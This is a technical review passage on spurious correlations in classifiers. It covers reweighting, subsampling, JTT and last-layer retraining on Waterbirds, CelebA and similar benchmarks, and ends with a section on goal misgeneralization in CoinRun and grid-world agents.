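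Even with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. To correct for the larger drop in small groups, the researchers added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of examples in the group and *C* is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. The correction depends on a group's size, not its share of the data, so this improvement suggests that having few examples is a problem in itself.

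### Why subsampling works when reweighting stops working

When a classifier gets an example right by a wide margin γ, the logistic loss is about *e*^−γ. Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

*w e*^−γ = *e*^−(γ − ln *w*),

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln *w*. A waterbird on land has 62.5 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is worth 4.1 units of margin. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, further training increases all the margins without limit, and a fixed difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. The reweighted classifier therefore approaches the same max-margin solution as one with ordinary training.

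Discarding examples can change that solution, because the classifier no longer has to fit them. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, 5% counterexamples and a core feature that is wrong 10% of the time, a classifier had to memorize 50 exceptions if it used the shortcut and 100 if it used the core feature. A balanced subsample of 100 images still contains 50 exceptions to the shortcut, but only about 10 to the core feature.

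Experiments on CelebA are consistent with this account. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper, a large network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of any reweighted network, large or small.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric reason why extra majority examples can do harm. In one dimension, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and the training set has 3,498 examples of one and 56 of the other. The most extreme value is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean in the larger sample and about 2.1 in the smaller. The boundary therefore shifts from the midpoint between the class means toward the smaller class by half the difference,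 or about 0.7 standard deviations.

Keeping 56 examples of each class moves the boundary back to the middle, on average. If the values had a hard upper limit, as in a uniform distribution, the larger sample could not extend much further than the smaller one, and discarding data would make no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal groups within balanced classes.

Deep networks behave much as the linear theory suggests. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across four benchmarks fell by 12 points with reweighting and 10.3 with group DRO, but only 1.5 with subsampling.

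### Results on the benchmarks

The gains on Waterbirds look large, but the figures that researchers usually compare come from three different papers. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of about 75% for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues report 87.6% for reweighting and 89.1% for subsampling, and Sagawa and colleagues (2019) report 91.4% for group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested all the methods under the same conditions, trying 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, with five runs per combination. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds. The table shows the worst-group accuracies, including those for Just Train Twice (JTT), which doesn't need group labels for the training data.

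| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

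By this comparison, reweighting gains only 2 points on Waterbirds and subsampling about 4. The baseline is probably high because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The two groups' baselines differ even more on CelebA, where Kirichenko and colleagues got 46.9% from ordinary training.

Group DRO has the highest average because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for subsampling. Only 7% of the MultiNLI pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut is useful for few examples. Idrissi and colleagues think balancing is too drastic in such a case. Subsampling MultiNLI keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 training pairs.

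Subsampling matched reweighting on Waterbirds with fewer than half as many counterexamples, which suggests that their share mattered more than their number. But the networks were pretrained, so they may have needed few examples of each group. The comparison also gives little evidence about the effect of having more than 240 counterexamples.

Early stopping also made reweighting partly a form of subsampling in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds. They implemented reweighting by drawing examples from every group with equal probability, and the best network trained this way stopped after 3 epochs. If an epoch is 4,795 draws, the network had trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times but had not yet trained on about a third of the landbirds on land.

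### Finding counterexamples without group labels

Group reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all require someone to label the spurious feature in every training example. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by using a network's own errors to find the counterexamples. They trained a first network for a limited number of epochs and recorded which training examples it misclassified. They then trained a second network on data that repeated each of those examples several times, and chose the number of copies by tuning.

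On Waterbirds, the first network's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but the published rates imply that more than half of its errors were waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so the first network often misclassified them on either background. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list of errors lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's success therefore comes from balancing the classes.

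Liu and colleagues report that JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over four benchmarks. When Idrissi and colleagues compared methods under common conditions, JTT averaged only 0.6 points above ordinary training, which was better tuned and so left less room for improvement.

JTT still needs group labels for the validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small labeled set can be enough, since JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but halving that number reduced accuracy to 76.0%.

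Other methods also depend on these labels. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Half of the roughly 1,200 images in the Waterbirds validation set have the wrong background, so it contains about 600 counterexamples, compared with 240 in the training set. Researchers who tune on it use many extra counterexamples, even though the network never trains on them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as unbalanced as the training set, as it often would be in practice.

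Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a few group labels more directly. Ye and colleagues describe it as estimating the groups of the remaining training examples from those labels, then minimizing the worst-case loss. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SSA's worst-group accuracy is 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

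Qiao and colleagues themselves use labeled examples to choose a separate weight for every example in an unlabeled set. They first train a network on 90% of the training data. Then they keep its features fixed and repeatedly refit the last layer on the other 10%, adjusting the weights each time. They estimate how a slightly higher weight for example *i* would change the loss on a labeled target set with the influence function,

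−∇*L*_target^T *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where the gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that raising the weight should reduce the target loss. The method combines these estimates across groups with exponentially updated weights, as in group DRO.

Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. Leaving out *H* lowered the average of these four from 82.5% to 79.4%. The best networks did not give the groups equal total weight, so dividing by group share at best approximates the most useful weights. Accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the reweighted examples were given wrong class labels, because mislabeled counterexamples received weights close to zero. Ordinary group reweighting would give such errors more weight, along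 with everything else in a small group.

These results do not isolate the benefit of choosing weights, since retraining the last layer can itself improve worst-group accuracy.

### More weight or more counterexamples

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, varied the share of counterexamples in each training batch separately from the number of distinct counterexamples available. Counterexamples made up either 1% or 5% of the dataset and either 1% or 50% of each batch. They ran the experiment on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the spurious feature is a visual effect such as frost. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on test data in which the spurious feature is not strongly correlated with the class.

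| Counterexamples in dataset | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Starting from the first row, raising the share fiftyfold improved accuracy on Colored MNIST by 17 points, while supplying five times as many distinct counterexamples improved it by 28. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gains were 9 and 13 points. Extra weight therefore helped but could not replace new examples, and combining the two worked best.

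*Representation Matters* reaches a similar conclusion for groups in general. In this paper, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) model the expected loss on a group as

σ_g² *n*_g^−*p* + τ_g² *n*^−*q* + δ_g,

where *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group, *n* is the total number, and the other quantities are constants to be estimated. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group itself, and the second what it can learn from everyone's data. Reweighting changes neither number. In their experiments, reweighting and group DRO helped groups with too few examples, but less than a better-balanced training set did.

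This formula leaves out the harm that a spurious correlation can cause. If *n*_g stays the same, adding majority examples can only lower the predicted loss, but Sagawa and colleagues and Chaudhuri and colleagues found conditions in which discarding majority examples helps. A model of shortcut learning would also need a term for the group's share of the data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) argues that this share affects accuracy in some datasets and not in others, depending on how separable the groups are in a model's internal representation.

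The number of minority examples also sets a theoretical limit. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of problems with one rare class, no training method can guarantee an excess error below

1/(600 *n*_min^(1/3)),

where *n*_min is the number of examples of the rare class. Halving this limit takes eight times as many rare examples, and no amount of reweighting or additional majority data changes it. The limit is far too low to predict accuracy on Waterbirds (0.04% for *n*_min = 56), and it describes the hardest problems in the family, not typical ones.

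There is less evidence about the effect of variety. Lee and colleagues attribute their results to more diverse counterexamples, but their larger supply contained both more images and more varied ones. Separating the effects of number and variety would take sets of equal size, such as one with digits from a few writers and another with digits from many. Liu and colleagues replaced every example that JTT had selected with a random one from the same group, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. But JTT had already selected 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the replacements for that group could hardly have been more or less varied.

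## Does retraining the last layer on a small balanced set remove the shortcut?

A network that classifies birds by their background may still have learned what the birds look like, so changing how its last layer combines the features could be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in 2022. On the standard benchmarks, DFR roughly matches group DRO and needs group labels only for a small held-out set. But retrained networks can still respond to the spurious feature, and the method fails if a network never learned the core feature.

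### The procedure

ResNet-50 converts each image into 2,048 numbers, its features *z*. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. DFR replaces only these weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased training set, then discard its last layer.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and subsample every group to the size of the smallest.
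3. Compute the network's features for these examples and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, this means minimizing Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *z*ᵢ + *b*))) + λ Σ |*w*ⱼ|.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random subsamples and average the weights.

The last term in step 4, called L1 regularization, sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the features can outnumber the examples. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set has 532. A balanced set has 728 images for CelebA and 3,678 examples for MultiNLI, which has six groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with L1 regularization and 87.7% without it.

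### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs for ordinary training and DFR. In the main version of DFR, the balanced set came from the validation data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | DFR, training data reused | DFR, minority groups held back | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
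| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 69.9% |

The main version of DFR lowered average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, by 1 to 5 points, because the spurious feature helps on data with that mix. DFR's gains would also be smaller against a better-tuned baseline. They are about 7 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA when compared with Idrissi and colleagues' results for ordinary training.

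DFR also had access to extra counterexamples. A balanced set of 532 Waterbirds images contains 266, more than the 240 in the whole training set. For the fourth and fifth columns, Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data instead and used validation data only for tuning. For the fifth, they trained the features without minority examples and saved the minority examples for the last layer. Each balanced set then had only 112 counterexamples on Waterbirds, yet accuracy was close to group DRO's. Extra counterexamples therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

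Using the same minority examples for both stages worked less well on three of the four datasets. The network had already memorized those examples, so their features differed from those of new examples in the same groups, and reweighting the last layer cannot correct that difference.

On Colored MNIST, DFR made accuracy much less sensitive to the share of counterexamples in the original training data. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% at a correlation strength of 80%, 91.6% at 95%, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. Ordinary training scored 40.8% at a strength of 95% and zero at 99.5% and 100%. DFR retrained the last layer on a tenth of MNIST with random colours, which included about 4,800 counterexamples.

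### Features that a network represents but does not use

Kirichenko and colleagues infer that ordinary training taught the networks the core feature but gave it too little weight. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, while another is +1 for water and −1 for land. If their weights are 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. On a plain grey background the second feature is 0, so the waterbird scores +1 and the network classifies it correctly. The network's features contain the information about the bird, but the background determines the answer whenever the two conflict. In balanced data the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so retraining the last layer should reduce the background's weight to about zero.

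This would explain why the network trained without counterexamples reached 94% on birds against grey backgrounds. Networks trained at 95% correlation and on balanced data did about as well, with 93.7% and 94.7%. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

However, much of this ability probably came from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% worst-group accuracy by fitting a last layer to the features of a network trained only on ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) got 94% the same way with ConvNeXt Large, a bigger image network whose pretraining data included many of the same kinds of birds. Training its features on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature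 learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

CelebA is better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data. Fitting a last layer to ImageNet features gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 88.3% when the features came from a network trained on CelebA. A network trained on CelebA from random weights reached 85.0% with DFR, so it learned most of the features it needed from the biased data.

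The Dominoes networks also started from random weights. When the digit in the top half of an image is blacked out, the black area may still influence a network's answer, because it looks more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tested what the networks had learned by decoding, which means training a linear classifier on balanced data to predict the label from a network's features. At correlation strengths of 95% and 99%, the decoded accuracy was close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even when the bottom halves showed cars and trucks.

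A retrained last layer can decode the core feature well even if the network never specifically learned it, because features learned for one purpose can be useful for another. To check for this, the researchers trained networks only on the digits 0 and 1, then fitted a last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The original networks did better than this on all three tasks at correlation strengths of 95% and 99%. At 100%, where there are no counterexamples, they did clearly better only on 7s and 9s, where they reached 99%, so there was no sign that they had learned features specific to clothes or vehicles.

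The distinction between representing and using a feature also helps explain how group DRO works. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO with early stopping. Retraining the last layer of each model with DFR brought these figures to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across their six image and text datasets, no method designed to help minority groups beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points after DFR. Group DRO seems to work mainly by changing the weights in the last layer, even though it trains the entire network.

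### When the features are missing

Retraining the last layer cannot supply information that the features lack. On Dominoes with cars and trucks, decoding failed when the correlation was 100% and the much easier digit alone could predict every label. On Waterbirds without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

Kirichenko and colleagues reset different numbers of layers to random weights, retrained them on the balanced set, and found that retraining more of the network did not help.

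| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The bottom row shows how little a network can learn from a few hundred images when trained from scratch. It is not evidence against adjusting all the layers of a pretrained network. When the researchers adjusted all the layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, using only the balanced set, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

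DFR achieves higher worst-group accuracy when the network has better features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of these datasets and found that those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. ConvNeXt Large reached, at best, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Results were less uniform on images unlike those in ImageNet. For satellite photographs, where the spurious feature was the region of the world, a smaller ConvNeXt reached 50.6%, above the previous best of 47.6%. On chest X-rays, DFR often brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that the networks had already weighted their features well, but a lack of useful features could produce the same result.

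### How balanced does the retraining set need to be?

The share of counterexamples also matters when retraining the last layer, because that layer can learn a shortcut from the retraining data. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) started with balanced sets and gradually replaced examples from the worst groups with others of the same class. With only a quarter of the original worst-group examples left, retraining still achieved 67% of the full gain over ordinary training, averaged over four datasets. On CelebA, a quarter means 23 blond men alongside 161 blond women. Here too, then, adding counterexamples helps most when they are rare.

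They also tried retraining without labels for the spurious feature. The simplest method gives each class equal weight and ignores groups. Another, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), selects the held-out examples on which the final network's predictions differ most from those of a version saved early in training. Someone then labels these examples by class, sometimes as few as 20, and the last layer is retrained on them. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs.

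| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Equal groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments figures are higher than those of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because this version combines all demographic identities into one feature. SELF nearly matched DFR on three datasets but still needed a small set with group labels to choose its settings. The high figure for Waterbirds without balancing is misleading because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced.

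LaBonte and colleagues reported a further gain, which they called a "free lunch", from holding out 5% of the training data, training the network on the rest, and then retraining the last layer on the held-out part. Both stages gave each class equal weight. Although both parts of the data had the same group imbalance, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over training on all the data at once, but it fell on the MultiNLI dataset.

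Hill and colleagues later found that retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for each stage, while holding the amount of data constant. They also found a less surprising explanation for the apparent gains on CelebA and CivilComments, which came largely from a weak baseline, because the method of class balancing used there harms ordinary training.

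In the same experiment, retraining only the last layer with DFR at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the entire network at that ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. For pretrained networks like these, the minority fraction seems to affect worst-group accuracy mainly through the weights of the last layer. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.

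### Remaining reliance on the shortcut

A network can have high worst-group accuracy and still use the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing. The table gives accuracy over five runs.

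| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR detected many more cancers but produced more false alarms, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. These figures are a weak test of whether DFR removed the shortcut. Before retraining, the network missed about as many cancers with a patch as without one, so the patches probably didn't cause the misses. A more likely cause is that only 12% of the training images were malignant. After retraining, accuracy for both classes was higher on images with a patch than on those without one. The last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut.

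Le and colleagues base their criticism mainly on activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. For some images, the maps still highlighted the patch after retraining. DFR gave a weight of zero to some features that responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas. But it kept other features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one, and a single weight cannot keep one response while removing the other.

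The researchers acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other datasets. A map of a single feature also doesn't prove that the patch affects the answer, because the last layer can cancel that feature's response to the patch with an opposite response from another feature.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, avoided this problem by changing the images and measuring the effect on the prediction. They used Dominoes images with a digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. They replaced each half in turn with the corresponding half of another image, then calculated the core feature's share of the total effect,

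*E*_core/(*E*_core + *E*_spu),

where each *E* is the size of the change in the network's output.

| Network | Core feature's share |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention pooling | 95.2% |
| Trained without a spurious correlation | 95.6% |

DFR closed slightly less than half of the gap between ordinary training and training without the correlation. This result supports Le and colleagues' conclusion more directly than their own maps do, although a change in the output may be too small to change the predicted class.

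Chew and Wang trace the remaining reliance on the shortcut to average pooling. Just before the last layer, the network has a set of grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Average pooling reduces each grid to its mean. If the same grid responds to a digit at the top and a wheel at the bottom, both responses go into one number, and the last layer cannot separate the two. Attention pooling uses a weighted mean instead, and the network learns from the balanced data which locations to weight more heavily. It outperformed DFR across six benchmarks. Dominoes suits it especially well because the two features never overlap.

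Another cause is the penalty on the squared size of a linear classifier's weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that this penalty favors directions in which the features vary most. If the background signal is five times as large as the bird signal, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is 1/25 as large. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary last layer by 13.5 points and also improved DFR, but it did not significantly improve DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI.

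Tests on ImageNet suggest that much of a network's preference for texture over shape can remain after its last layer is retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images in which an object's shape matched one class and its texture matched another. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on ImageNet images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with more pretraining, retraining the last layer on a mixture of ordinary and altered images raised the figure only from 36% to 39.9%.

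There is little newer evidence on whether larger models avoid these limits. Hill and colleagues, like Holstege and colleagues, still ran their main experiments on ResNet-50 and BERT. *$A^2$* (2026) uses vision transformers to compare DFR with a method that changes the input image to keep the spurious feature out of the network's representation. DFR can act only after the feature has entered that representation.

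## How rare can disambiguating episodes be before a game-playing agent learns the wrong goal?

Classifiers generally rely less on a shortcut when more of their training examples contradict it. Several groups have tested whether the same is true of agents by varying the share of training levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. In CoinRun, making 2% of the levels of this kind greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In two of three simpler games, agents still pursued the proxy at 1% and needed about 10% to stop.

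### Random coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place instead of at the right-hand end of the level. They tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without getting the coin. To check that the agents were still skilful, they also counted how often each one died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on.

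When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed moved coins far less often than when it never was, and larger shares helped further. If this experiment used the researchers' usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. The researchers plot the results without giving exact figures or the number of runs. They tested nothing between zero and 2%, so a much smaller share might have been enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but the original experiment showed only a large improvement.

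The version with no random coins remains a standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the term.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten runs. They varied where the coin could appear rather than how often it moved. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. However, disambiguating levels were common in this training. The coin could only be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so about two-thirds of the levels had a coin short of the end.

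### Coins collected by accident

An agent that only runs to the right still hits some coins on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. If an agent collects no more coins than this when they are visible, there is no evidence that it is pursuing them.

Even their agent that trained without randomly placed coins missed slightly fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so it may have been weakly attracted to them. Shah and colleagues found no such attraction. Their agent earned almost the same average reward whether or not it could see the coin.

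In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%. On a scale where the program scores zero and a perfect agent scores 100%, the trained agent scores only 8%.

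With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to seek the coin. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins. The researchers also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The invisible-coin test is a better baseline than the program because it compares the agent with itself, which keeps skill constant. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, but these figures come from an agent trained without it.

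*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could collect moved coins only by accident.

### How a proxy can be nearly optimal

Accidental successes also reduce the penalty for pursuing the proxy during training. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues describes when this penalty can be too small to matter. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε, the optimization error, of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, some policy within this margin pursues the proxy perfectly. When a share β of the levels after training is distinguishing, that policy's average return falls short of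 the best possible by more than β*C*, where *C* is the regret threshold that defines a distinguishing level.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In every level, choose behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. In distinguishing levels, choose behaviour that also has a regret greater than *C*, which exists by definition.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, this behaviour is optimal for the intended goal too, so it costs nothing.
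3. In distinguishing levels, it can cost at most 1, the full range of returns. The average cost in training is therefore at most α, which is no larger than ε.
4. After training, it costs more than *C* in a share β of levels and nothing in the rest.

For example, let α be 2%, and suppose the best policy earns 1 in every level. A policy that pursues the proxy and earns nothing in distinguishing levels has an average training return of

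0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the optimum, it can stop at this policy.

In CoinRun the penalty is smaller. If the agent collects 55.5% of moved coins in passing, as the simple program did, its average return is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.555 = 0.991.

The shortfall is now only 0.009. In general, it equals α times the proxy policy's average regret in distinguishing levels, which is 0.445 here. With an error ε of 0.02, this policy would count as approximately optimal until α reached 0.02/0.445, or about 4.5%. Keeping α above ε therefore doesn't guarantee that training will rule out the proxy.

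The theorem proves only that training could produce such a policy. A policy that collects every coin lies within the same margin. In CoinRun at 2%, pursuing the proxy reduced the return by less than 1%, yet most of the misgeneralization disappeared. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are not modelling inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Since ε is also unknown in their experiments, the theorem can't predict the share at which agents will start to learn the intended goal.

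Inductive bias can be hard to predict. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't favour one feature over the other in either experiment.

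### A proxy that is often slightly wrong

An agent can also keep following a proxy that most training levels contradict, if each contradiction reduces its reward only slightly. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since the proxy was no longer perfect in training.

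This is probably because the error lowers the return so little. If the region is a square four cells wide, the cheese is outside the exact corner in 94% of levels, but a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around will still find it soon. The researchers discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of ten steps lowers the return by only 1%. The same habit would fail badly if the cheese were on the other side of the maze. Widening the region therefore mainly changes how wrong the proxy is, while adding randomly placed coins in CoinRun changes how often it is wrong.

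*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) repeated the maze experiment with regions up to size 10, mainly to test GPT-4 feedback as a remedy. Agents without the feedback again generalized better as the region grew.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels. They built three games on 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls and varied the share, α, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table gives the approximate share at which agents generalized correctly after ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels.

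| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs one key for each chest. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects all the keys wastes time. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on the dish in most training levels and elsewhere in the distinguishing levels.

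When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents still earned high returns in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they reliably reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. A general lack of skill therefore doesn't explain their low returns on the intended goal. When the researchers used an adversary to choose levels with high regret, agents usually needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal.

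These failures did not come from a shortage of different examples. Each network update used 256 newly generated levels, or about 1.6 million over the 200 million training steps in Cheese in the Corner. At α = 1%, the mouse therefore trained on about 15,600 distinguishing levels and still preferred the corner. Waterbirds has only 240 counterexamples, although its networks were pretrained. The true share of useful levels was slightly below α because walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing.

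Agents also generalized to some cheese positions but not others. For one training run per condition, the researchers moved the cheese to every free cell of the same maze. With a larger α, the mouse could find the cheese in more of the maze, but some agents still had blind spots, positions where they did poorly, which an average return can hide.

### Why the games differ

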